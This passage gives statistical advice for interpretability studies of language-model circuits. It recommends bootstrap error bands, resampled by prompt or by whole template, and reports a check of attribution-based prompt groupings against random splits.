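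When there are too many prompts for a heat map, separate curves for groups chosen in advance are the next best option. Each curve needs an error band, because a smooth curve can still be imprecise. Every point usually comes from the same prompts, so an unusual sample shifts the whole curve. The researcher can estimate the band by repeatedly sampling prompts from the test set, with replacement, and recomputing the curve each time. If many prompts share a template, the researcher should sample whole templates instead of individual prompts.

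Groups found by looking at the results need a further check, because almost any split of noisy data shows some pattern. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts automatically by their attribution scores, found a circuit for each group, and mapped every circuit's faithfulness on every test prompt. They then made the same maps for random splits of the prompts. Of the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, four had maps with two clear blocks when prompts were grouped by attribution scores, and two had maps with a visible boundary when prompts were split at random. For the other pairs, the maps were not consistently more structured than the random ones.
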